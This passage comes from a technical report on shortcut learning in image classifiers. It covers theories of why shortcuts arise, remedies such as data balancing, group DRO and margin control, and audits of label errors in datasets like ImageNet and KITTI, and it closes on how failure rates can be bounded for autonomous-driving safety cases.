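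If λ stays constant, the outcome can be better. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough share of conflicting samples, the network eventually learned the XOR rule and classified both groups perfectly, although part of it went on using the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case. In their simplified calculation for a single unit of the network, the XOR weights grow at the rate

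*R*(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ),

which is about 0.40 when 10% of the samples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do. A thinly populated cell would then delay the right rule more than fourfold, compared with one ten times fuller, without ruling it out.

This account conflicts with the margin explanation in one respect. For the XOR task, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the max-margin classifier is a network that uses only the XOR rule, so the tendency towards large margins would eventually favour the correct rule. The model learns the shortcut because of the path training takes over a limited number of steps. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, the shortcut is part of the solution that training approaches in the limit, so more training does not remove it.

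Gradient starvation, another theory of how features compete, also holds that a feature learned first can deprive others of the updates needed to learn them. Its central result assumes that different training samples have almost nothing in common. Puli and colleagues show that their linear task violates this assumption because samples with the same label can share a large cue. The theory therefore does not explain their example, though it may apply elsewhere.

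### Shortcuts without the margin effect

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the pull towards large margins is not the only major cause. They studied linear networks trained with squared error, which penalises outputs above the target as well as below it, so training does not keep increasing the margins. Their data form large clusters, where cue and label agree, and small clusters, where they conflict, with random variation inside each cluster.

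In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the size of the weight that the best linear model gives to cluster *k*'s direction is

*w*ₖ = πₖ / (*v* + πₖ),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data and *v* is the average variance within clusters. If *v* is zero, every direction gets a weight of 1, however small its cluster. If *v* is 0.25, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 5% gets 0.17. The model favours the large clusters because errors there cost more in total. This is a property of the best linear solution for the whole distribution, so neither longer training nor more data of the same kind would change it.

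Puli and colleagues propose penalising large outputs to keep margins equal. Lim and colleagues also tested such a penalty and found that shortcuts persisted. With squared error, the penalty did not change the boundary between the classes.

Both results can be right, because they concern different data. Puli and colleagues assume a stable feature that is perfect and that a linear model can use directly. Minimising squared error would solve their task, since a weight of 1 on the stable feature makes every error zero. They prove that no other weights give equal margins on all samples when there are more samples than dimensions. In the clusters of Lim and colleagues, the variation also blurs the stable feature, so a linear model gains accuracy on average by relying more on the large clusters. The disagreement is so partly about which case real images resemble. A bird's body may determine its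 label perfectly, but a network has to extract the body from pixels, and its version of that feature may be noisy. Puli and colleagues also found that some labels were wrong in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits used to study shortcuts in recognising hair colour.

### Accuracy in each cell

All of these explanations can apply even when every cell contains samples. Counting samples therefore cannot show that a model has avoided the shortcut, even if the smallest cell has 50. Checking the balance would reveal the uneven counts in the linear example, but evening them out might not solve the problem.

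Testing each cell separately would expose the shortcut here, because the cue is a listed attribute. Suppose a developer tests the linear model on 1,000 new samples from the original source. Overall accuracy would be about 84%, but it would be about 90% in two cells and 30% in the two conflicting cells. Each conflicting cell would have about 50 test samples, enough to place its accuracy between roughly 17% and 43% with 95% confidence.

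The same pattern appears with photographs. Waterbirds is a standard test set for shortcuts, in which 95% of the training images of each type of bird have the matching background. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on it and recorded its predictions in all four cells:

| Bird | Background | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 93% |
| Waterbird | Land | 47% |
| Landbird | Water | 76% |
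| Landbird | Land | 99% |

A model can score high on average and still do much worse on some groups. Bayat and colleagues report that a model with standard training averaged 95.6% on CelebA but scored 47.2% on its worst group.

The test samples must be new, because on the training data the linear model is 100% accurate in every cell, including the two where it has only memorised the noise. Near-copies of training samples could be almost as misleading. A video frame recorded a moment after a training frame shares most of its incidental details, so a model might classify it correctly from memory. Sorting the same 1,000 results by an attribute unrelated to the cue would also hide the shortcut, because accuracy would be about 84% in every cell.

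## Does balancing the data or changing the training method remove the shortcut?

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Its 4,795 training images include all four combinations of bird and background, but only 56 show a waterbird on land. An obvious remedy is to even out the numbers until the background no longer helps predict the bird. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, call this joint balancing and work out when it succeeds.

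### Full cells and balanced cells

Joint balancing makes the label and a listed attribute statistically independent in the training data. If *P* is the original distribution of inputs *X*, labels *Y* and attribute values *Z*, the balanced distribution is

*Q*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *P*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) × *P*(*Y*)*P*(*Z*) / *P*(*Y*, *Z*).

The fraction acts as a weight on each sample. It is above 1 for combinations that are rarer than they would be if label and attribute were independent, and below 1 for combinations that are more common. For Waterbirds, the formula gives these weights:

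| Bird | Background | Training images | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 0.78 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 5.18 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 14.73 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 0.27 |

With these weights, 74% of each type of bird has a land background, so the background no longer helps predict the type of bird. Developers can apply the weights to the loss or use them as sampling probabilities. They can also copy rare images or discard common ones until all the cells are the same size, but discarding would leave only 224 images here.

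Having some images in every cell is a much weaker requirement, which the original Waterbirds data already meet. Balancing the labels alone isn't enough either, and can make the cue, here the background, less balanced. Suppose a quarter of the images show waterbirds, all on water, and a third of the landbirds are also on water. Half of all the images then have a water background. Equalising the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds raises that share to two thirds and leaves every waterbird on water.

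Balancing every attribute at once quickly becomes impossible as the number of attributes grows. De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens (2024) point out in *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution* that the portraits in CelebA have 40 yes-or-no attributes, so a perfectly balanced version would need equal numbers of images in each of 2⁴⁰ combinations (about 1.1 trillion). CelebA has only 162,770 training images, so developers have to choose which attributes to balance.

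### When balancing works

Schrouff and colleagues describe each task with a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one variable influences another. The graph shows which parts of the input depend on the label, the listed attribute, or both. They tested four graphs. For three of them, a network had to classify handwritten digits as small (below five) or large, with coloured noise covering the top of each image. In the basic version, 95% of the small digits had red noise and 90% of the large ones had blue noise.

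The fourth task was to predict from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful. The cue was an artificial suffix added to common words, such as "thexxxx" for "the". The table shows accuracy on test data in which the cues no longer predicted the label.

| Task | Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one known cue | Original | 72% | 38% |
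| Digits, one known cue | Jointly balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Digits, a known cue and an unlisted one | Balanced for the known cue | 65% | 56% |
| Digits, cue entangled with the label | Jointly balanced | 67% | 0% |
| Reviews | Balanced for the label only | 56% | 9% |
| Reviews | Jointly balanced | 58% | 40% |

With one known cue, balancing works because the digit affects only the handwriting and the attribute affects only the noise. Once balancing breaks the statistical link between the digit and the attribute, only the handwriting predicts the label. When the researchers tried to recover the noise colour from the network's internal representation of each image, they succeeded 99.6% of the time for the original network and 48.6% for the balanced one, which is no better than guessing.

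To test an unlisted cue, Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross at the top left or top right of the image. In the original data, it was on one side for 80% of the small digits and on the other side for 90% of the large ones. They balanced the data so that the four combinations of label and noise colour were equally common, but they did not balance the cross. A developer who had listed only colour would have seen no imbalance, yet the cross still predicted the label and the network learned to use it. Accuracy was 77% on data like the training data and 65% when the cross no longer predicted the label.

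In the entangled version, the noise is red only when the label is "small" and the listed attribute is 0, and blue otherwise. After balancing, the label and the attribute are independent, but the colour still helps to predict the label. Red noise occurs only with small digits, and two thirds of the images with blue noise are labelled "large". The group with 0% accuracy is presumably large digits with red noise, which never occurred in training. Counting the images by listed attribute could not have revealed this gap, though counting them by visible colour would have. A more natural example is the colour of a bear's fur, which depends on both the animal and its surroundings.

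In the review task, the text influences the label, whereas in the digit task the label influences the image. A hidden factor also influences both the review's label and its suffix. Selecting reviews to make the label and suffix independent therefore creates a new link between the text's content and the suffix. The balanced model relied less on the suffix, but its accuracy on data like its training data was only 57%, compared with 66% for the model trained with balanced labels alone. This problem is more likely when predicting an outcome from its causes than in object recognition, where the object determines what the image looks like.

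Schrouff and colleagues derive two conditions from these cases. If both hold, the best model for the balanced data ignores the cue and is still as accurate as possible. First, among samples with the same label, the stable feature must be unrelated to the listed attribute. Second, once the attribute is known, the rest of the input must carry no further information about the label or the stable feature. The reviews violate the first condition, and the green cross and the entangled colour violate the second. Counting samples cannot show that the second condition holds, because it concerns everything in the images that nobody listed.

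Real photographs gave an intermediate result. About half the women in CelebA are blond but only about 7% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut for hair colour. Training on a balanced set of 4,096 images raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, with average accuracy at 84%. Starting from a pre-trained network raised these figures to 73% and 87%, so a considerable gap between worst-group and average accuracy remained in both cases. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from another attribute, which they did not identify or balance.

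The conditions also describe the best model for a whole distribution, which training on a limited sample may not find. Puli and colleagues note that standard training approaches the max-margin solution in the limit, and that weighting the samples doesn't change this solution because every sample still needs a margin of at least 1. Discarding samples does change the solution, but a model can memorise the smaller dataset more easily.

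*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a setting where balancing the data was harmful. After majority samples were discarded until the shortcut was right no more often than chance, six of the eight small two-layer models did not learn the general rule in any run, and the best learned it in 10% of runs. When the majority share was far from that level, 77% to 93% of runs succeeded on three of the four tasks. The paper proposes that when the data are very uneven, a model quickly gets the majority right, after which the conflicting samples have more influence on training. It did not test weighting, and models this small are weak evidence about large image classifiers, but the result counts against treating balance as a safe default.

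### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues left the data as they were and changed what training minimises. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), divides the samples into groups by label and cue. Standard training minimises the average loss over all samples, whereas group DRO minimises

max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the model does badly on that group. It needs to know the group of every training image, but not of the images the finished model classifies. A developer who has sorted a dataset into coverage cells already knows the groups for the listed attributes. But the main experiments used only four or six groups, and a supplementary one used 64, far fewer than the 16,856 cells in the road-sign example.

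The results on Waterbirds depended strongly on how far the researchers let the network fit the training data:

| Training settings | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

With the usual settings, standard training and group DRO both classified every training image correctly. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so minimising the largest group loss did little to change how the network fitted the rare groups. On CelebA, both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from memorising everything. Standard training then improves the average by fitting the rare group less well, while group DRO keeps the rare group's accuracy higher.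 Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7% with the penalty and 88.3% with early stopping.

### A shift inside one cell

Group DRO protects against changes in how often each group occurs. It assumes that the images within a group stay similar, which is doubtful for a group with few training images. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this assumption in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* by changing the make-up of the smallest group. In CelebA, where this group is blond men, they removed those with glasses from the training set and those without glasses from the test set, and left the other three groups unchanged.

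| Method | Worst group, original CelebA | Worst group, shifted CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

LISA mixes images from different groups, DFR retrains the last layer of a network on balanced data, and PDE starts with a balanced subset and gradually adds the rest. All three use group labels. Jo and colleagues' method extends group DRO. For each training image, it finds a small change to the network's internal representation that raises the loss, and trains on the changed version. It allows larger changes in smaller groups, because a few images are less likely to show the group's full range. The method reduced the drop in accuracy but did not prevent it.

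The problem again barely showed in average accuracy, which for Group DRO was 92.6% on the original data and 92.4% after the shift. A coverage table based on hair colour and gender would also have looked complete, since its cell for blond men contained images both before and after the shift. Changing every blond man in the test from no glasses to glasses is an extreme shift, so the size of the drop doesn't predict what would happen in ordinary use. But the drop shows that a remedy's success in a cell can depend on attributes the table leaves out.

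Jo and colleagues made the corresponding change to Waterbirds, restricting the waterbirds on land to waterfowl in training and to seabirds in testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy unexpectedly rose from 90.6% to 91.7%, because the original dataset had labelled three landbird species as waterbirds. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1% without the shift, so the shift did lower its accuracy. Correcting the labels reduced the measured worst-group error from 9.4% to 5.9%, so more than a third of the apparent remaining error came from labelling mistakes in the benchmark.

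### Remedies without group labels

Group labels are often missing for the cue that matters, so several methods try to work without them. One is to guess which samples conflict with the shortcut and give them more weight. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the automatic search flagged about twice as many samples as the minority groups contain. The result comes from one run on one dataset.

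Puli and colleagues trace shortcuts to unequal margins, and their remedy is margin control. It penalises margins above a chosen level, which encourages the model to give every sample about the same margin. In one version, the loss is the usual log-loss up to a threshold *u*. Beyond it, a margin of *u* + *a* has the same loss as a margin of *u* − *a*, so the loss is lowest at *u*. In the artificial task from their theory, margin control raised a neural network's test accuracy from below 50% to 100%.

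The gains were smaller on real data. Puli and colleagues tested four versions on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and models can use mentions of demographic groups as a shortcut. None of the versions uses group labels in training. The researchers first used group labels to choose settings, such as the learning rate, and to decide when to stop training, then repeated the experiment without any group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the range across the four versions.

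| Dataset | Group labels used to choose settings? | Standard training | Margin control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every version improved on standard training in every row, although each figure averages only two runs. Just Train Twice, an older method that gives more weight to samples a first model appears to get wrong, was less dependable. It scored 53.3% on CelebA, worse than standard training, when its settings were chosen without group labels. Margin control still misclassified at least 17% of the worst group in every row. The theory behind it is also weaker for large networks, because a network with more parameters than samples can achieve equal margins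 in many ways besides relying on the stable feature.

The way researchers choose settings affects their results, which makes studies harder to compare. Choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on ordinary validation data can favour one that relies on a shortcut. The models in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) relied heavily on shortcuts after the researchers tuned them this way. Such choices may explain why accuracy with standard training ranges from 57% to 75% in the worst Waterbirds group across the studies that test remedies. A remedy's gain is therefore meaningful only against the baseline in the same study.

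### New backgrounds for old objects

If developers know that the background is the likely shortcut, they can create the missing combinations of object and background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a small network to find the bird, using 287 images in which someone had marked the patches the bird occupied. A second network filled the hole each bird left in its background. The researchers then pasted the birds, at varying sizes, positions and angles, onto randomly chosen backgrounds and trained a classifier on the results.

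The hardest Waterbirds test removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data, leaving only two of the four bird-background combinations. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with standard training and 27.6% with group DRO, which cannot upweight a group that has no training examples. Background swapping reached 92.2%. The next-best method, which also edits images but needs the exact outline of every bird, reached 79.1%. Standard training on the original data, which has all four combinations, reached only 74.9%. For this cue, editing the images helped more than having full coverage in the original dataset.

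Results on other datasets varied more. On computer-generated pictures of four vehicle types in four environments, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. In the hardest test with dog pictures, it rose only from 51.3% to 64.3%. The method also depends on finding the object properly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the marked patches left out parts of the bird, but only slightly when they included some background. Swapping backgrounds cannot remove a cue on the object itself, and pasting a bird at random may put it somewhere unrealistic.

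Zlotnikov and colleagues tried a similar remedy on a YOLO object detector, retraining it after adding about 11,000 edited images, or roughly 9%, to the COCO training photographs. They made five versions of the extra data, one with new backgrounds and four in which they shrank, enlarged, rotated or moved an object. On 990 unedited test photographs, missed objects fell by 8.9% to 21.1% and average precision rose by 1.1% to 2.6%. The detectors also made 22% to 36% more predictions, which may explain part of the drop in missed objects.

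All five versions also did better than the original on edited images, but the researchers call the recovery partial. Moving objects to new scenes had raised missed detections in their YOLO model by 159%. Even if the largest reduction, 21.1%, applied to those scenes, the detector would still miss about twice as many objects as in the original photographs.

### What developers can claim about a cue

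Developers who have identified a cue can support a fairly specific claim about it. They can balance the data for that cue or train for the worst-performing group, then test every combination of label and cue on new images. They can also vary the correlation between cue and label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests each remedy on data with the same correlation as in training, with no correlation, and with the correlation reversed. A model that ignores the cue should do about equally well on all three. The claim covers only the cue values tested and the kinds of image included in each combination, as the example of blond men with glasses shows.

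Even for a named cue, reducing the model's reliance on it may not make the model accurate enough. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the model had to detect stop signs in 95% of frames. Among the image remedies here, only the method of Jo and colleagues exceeded 95% in the worst group, reaching 95.1% on the corrected Waterbirds labels. The comparison is rough, because telling two types of bird apart is a different task from detecting signs. But a safety case would need to report the accuracy in the worst cell after the remedy, because a large improvement can still leave it below the requirement.

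The evidence about unnamed cues is weaker. Margin control does not require developers to identify the shortcut, but Puli and colleagues measured its gains only for recorded cues. Those gains make it more plausible that the method also reduces reliance on other cues, but they don't show by how much. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, also cites a study by Li and colleagues in which reducing one shortcut increased the models' dependence on others. After applying a remedy, developers therefore need to repeat their tests for the other cues they know about, including those the model did not previously rely on.

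## How many labels are wrong in widely used datasets?

Balancing, group DRO and other remedies for shortcuts train on the recorded labels, and a coverage check counts the same labels. If someone has labelled a 40 mph sign as a 60 mph sign, the check counts the image as an example of a 60 mph sign. To find out how often this happens, researchers relabel the data more carefully and compare the two sets of labels. They have mostly done this for public research datasets, so their figures show how many errors common labelling methods produce, not the error rate in a manufacturer's own data.

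### Confident learning

Labelling everything twice is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used models to select which labels people should check. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they applied a method called confident learning to ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio.

The method needs a model's probabilities for each example, from a model that has not trained on that example. For each class *j*, it sets a threshold:

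*t*ⱼ = the average probability of class *j* over all examples labelled *j*.

If an example has the label *i* but the model gives class *j* a probability of at least *t*ⱼ, the method counts the example as a probable *j*. If several classes reach their thresholds, it uses the most probable one. Each class has its own threshold, so a class that is hard for the model to predict requires less confidence than an easy one. After rescaling, these counts estimate how often examples of each class carry each other class's label, and therefore the total share of wrong labels, ρ. In a dataset of *n* examples, the method flags the ρ*n* labels whose predicted probabilities fall furthest below that of another class.

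Five workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then examined each flagged example. They saw sample images of the recorded class and of the class the model predicted, and chose one class, the other, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded class. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a sample of the flagged labels. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were errors, so counting every flagged label as an error would have roughly doubled the total.

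The average error rate was at least 3.3%. Rates ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles by players of an online game. The rate was 5.83% in the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes and which researchers commonly use as a test set.

These are lower bounds because the workers saw only the labels that the method flagged. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of them, which led Northcutt and colleagues to suggest a total closer to 20%. But in more than half of these cases, the recorded label was right and a second label also fitted. Excluding such cases, the experts' results for flagged and unflagged images imply that roughly 9% of ImageNet's labels name something the image does not show.

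In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of the standard dataset for sorting documents by type and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. A dataset with a low average error rate can therefore still have a high error rate in a particular coverage cell.

### Why the ImageNet estimate doubled

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set. They trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups, and had them study each class and write a definition before labelling any of its images. The annotators drew a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that stood out at first sight. They could consult reference works and suggestions from models. A second round of checking is under way, but the team expects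 only minor changes.

About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Several labels are valid for 33.3% of the images, usually because the image shows several objects. Volkov and colleagues count the original label as correct if it is one of the valid ones, which it usually is.

The estimate doubled mainly because the new annotators looked at every image. In 2021, crowd workers checked only the 5,440 images (10.9%) that confident learning had flagged, so they could not have found a 12% error rate even if every flagged label had been wrong. The new annotators also had more time and knowledge. The crowd workers spent about five seconds on each image, too little to tell a Saharan horned viper from a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. The new team corrected one such label by tracing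 the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

The counting rules also changed, but in a way that lowers the count. The new rule excludes images where most workers thought both labels fitted, which accounted for 597 of the 2,916 errors from 2021. Without them, the 2021 rate falls to 4.6%, so the rate more than doubled on comparable terms.

ImageNet's errors carry over into other test sets in two ways. Some test sets reuse its images, for instance with artificial blur or noise, and keep its labels. A developer who adds synthetic fog and rain to images to fill empty coverage cells could copy one wrong label into many cells in the same way. Other test sets contain new images but reuse ImageNet's list of classes, including its overlapping classes and misleading names.

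Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six test sets of the second kind by taking the images on which two dissimilar models agreed. On ImageNet, the models' shared answer conflicted with the corrected labels in 2% to 5% of cases, depending on the classes included. On the derived sets, it conflicted with the existing labels in 5% to 15%. The team attributes the difference to wrong labels, which gives at least 433 errors among the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, for example. This assumes that the two models make the same mistake equally often on both kinds of image, which is doubtful for sketches and for images chosen to be difficult. The figures are therefore better read as rough estimates than as firm lower bounds.

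### Missing boxes in street scenes

Object detection labels can be wrong in more ways than image classification labels, because an annotator has to find every object, draw a box around it and name it. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated all or part of two street-scene datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two datasets of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC.

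For each image and class, three annotators in turn placed a point on every object they could see, including doubtful ones. Two annotators drew or corrected a box for each point. At least 11 annotators then chose the object's class or answered that they could not tell, and the researchers recorded the share of votes for each class. Experts removed duplicates and looked for remaining gaps. For the Cityscapes training images, the team kept the original boxes and only added missing objects.

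The researchers compared old and new boxes by their overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. They counted an object as missing if its new box overlapped every original box by at most 0.1, and as misplaced if the best overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. They counted a class error if an old and a new box overlapped by more than 0.7 but had different classes.

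They counted errors under two rules. The loose rule includes objects of any size if at least half of the annotators agreed on the class. The strict rule requires 80% agreement and a height of at least 40 pixels. The table gives each type of error as a percentage of the original boxes.

| Dataset | Missing, loose | Misplaced, loose | Wrong class, loose | Missing, strict | Misplaced, strict | Wrong class, strict |
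|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% for KITTI means the annotators found 57 unlabelled objects for every 100 original boxes, not that 57% of the boxes were wrong. Penquitt and colleagues' claim that missing boxes are the main source of error in all four datasets holds only under the loose rule. Under the strict rule, misplaced boxes are more common than missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Class errors are rare under both rules.

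Much of the gap between 57.4% and 2.4% comes from a KITTI convention. The original annotators marked some areas "don't care" to show that they contained unlabelled objects, and the new annotators labelled those areas too. The next table uses the team's counts to separate the effects of these areas, object size and agreement, again as a percentage of the original boxes.

| Missing KITTI objects counted | Whole image | Outside "don't care" areas |
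|---|---|---|
| Any height, 50% agreement | 57.4% | 16.8% |
| At least 25 pixels tall, 50% agreement | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, 50% agreement | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, 80% agreement | 2.4% | 1.0% |

About 71% of the missing objects were in "don't care" areas, where KITTI's annotators had left them out on purpose. Most of the others were small.

The strict rule works well for finding obvious oversights, but it may leave out objects a car needs to detect. With a camera whose focal length is 720 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall at about 31 metres. At 80 metres, the range required of the stop-sign detector in Paterson and colleagues' example, the same person would be only 15 pixels tall.

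The new labels are also incomplete. Experts judged that, in 600 KITTI images, the original labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects and the new ones missed 11.6%. The new annotation had dropped 849 original KITTI boxes, and the experts found on review that 594 of them should have stayed.

Two smaller studies also found many gaps in KITTI's labels. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), correcting 97 images by hand raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study limited to pedestrians, found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Even the best automatic methods for finding these errors missed up to 66% of them. In the larger study, ranking a detector's unmatched boxes by confidence worked better than the specialised methods, but at its best setting on KITTI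 it still missed 38% of the errors.

Some labelling errors are systematic. Many vehicles use lidar, a sensor that measures distance by scanning the scene with laser light. A moving object changes position during the scan, so a box drawn around all its measurements can be misplaced. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, with fast-moving objects the most affected. The largest error is five times the 50-centimetre tolerance for a pedestrian's position in the AMLAS example. Asking more annotators would not necessarily help, because they could all draw the same misplaced box from the same measurements.

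### Test sets built from failures

Developers often collect the cases their models get wrong and use them as a harder test. Some of these images may be difficult, but a model can also appear to fail when its answer is right and the label is wrong. Guo (2026) used 103 image classifiers and the new ImageNet labels in *Hard or Mislabeled?* to measure how often label errors end up in such collections.

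All 66 of the classifiers in one group disagreed with the original label on 1,892 images. Among those where the new annotation was clear, 61% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% in the whole validation set. Guo explains the increase with a simple identity:

θ = π*c* / *f*,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the original collection, *f* is the share of all images that the selection keeps, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that it keeps, and θ is the resulting share of wrong labels. Here, the selection kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the selected images were what a developer would want from such a test, with a correct label, a single labelled object and no model that recognised it.

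Stricter selection raised the share of wrong labels, by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of selected images halved. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, only 0.8% of the test labels conflict with the most common human answer, yet about half of the images left after the strictest selections had wrong labels.

The share of wrong labels varies among test sets built from images that models failed to classify. ImageNet-Hard contains images that a model got wrong under all 324 crops tried, and for 32% of those taken from ImageNet, none of the answers the test accepts is correct. In ImageNet-A, Guo found wrong labels in 10% of the images that an annotator could judge, about the same as in ImageNet. After the models failed, people selected clear images of single objects for ImageNet-A, which may have removed many errors. The 10% estimate is uncertain because it comes from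 one annotator, who could not decide on 60 of the 200 images.

A collection of hard driving scenes therefore needs its labels rechecked before anyone uses it as evidence. Developers can also choose scenes by a condition such as heavy rain, without looking at the model's answers. This avoids favoring scenes where the model disagrees with the label, although rain may also make the scenes harder to label.

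### What counts as wrong

ImageNet's validation set now has several published error rates, even though the images have not changed:

| Measured by | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers | Flagged label that fewer than three of five workers chose | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, with experts | Also problems in unflagged images, including a second valid label | about 20% |
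| Volkov and colleagues | Label matches no noticeable object in the image | 12% |
| Guo, with the same annotations | The same, leaving out images where annotators were unsure | 11.1% |
| Guo, with an older relabelling called ReaL | Raters did not accept the original label | 15.7% |

Another audit, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), arrives at 8.09% by comparing original and corrected labels for 30,908 of the images.

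Even similar error rates can refer to different images. In the two relabellings that Guo used, the original label is wrong for 11.1% and 15.7% of images, but the two agree on whether it is right for only 86% of images. So the original label is wrong under both relabellings for only about 6% of images, and under at least one for about 20%.

Some of these disagreements have a factual answer. The snake in the photograph was a sidewinder even if annotators couldn't recognise it. In other cases, the image doesn't contain enough information to settle the label. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin. Annotators would call the cream body paint at a festival and sunscreen on a beach, but it could be either in both photographs. Recording the share of votes for each label preserves this uncertainty. On KITTI, about 42% of the objects that the loose rule counts as missing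 had less than 80% agreement on their class.

Many other disagreements are about conventions. Annotators have to know whether a toy gun counts as a gun, whether to label a car seen in a mirror, and whether a row of parked bicycles needs one box or twenty. COCO allows a single box around a crowd, so when the new annotators labelled each member separately, many of the additional boxes counted as missing from the original labels. The number of labelled carrots rose by 450%. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling rules for COCO or KITTI and had to infer them from the existing boxes, so they could not always tell whether an apparent error was an oversight or deliberate.

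Changing a class's definition can also make wrong labels correct. ImageNet's class "ear, spike" was supposed to contain ears of grain in general, but nearly all its images show corn. Volkov and colleagues preferred to revise such definitions to fit the images.

For a safety case, the labelling convention has to follow from what the system must do. KITTI has separate classes for pedestrians and sitting people, so labelling someone sitting on a kerb as a pedestrian would be an error under its rules. But a car must avoid hitting either, so a developer whose requirement covers everyone near the road would need to merge the two classes before counting errors.

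## How do wrong labels change the failure rate that a safety case can claim?

A safety case usually needs a number, such as the largest share of stop signs that a detector may miss. The failure rate measured on a test set can differ from the true rate because the test set is only a sample and because some labels are wrong. Standard statistics can put a limit on the sampling error, and a larger test set reduces it, but a larger test set does not reduce the error from wrong labels.

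### Bounding a failure rate from a test

If a model fails on a share *p* of the images it will meet, it gets *n* independent test images right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a tester sees no failures. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 images can claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.001. At 99.99% confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2.

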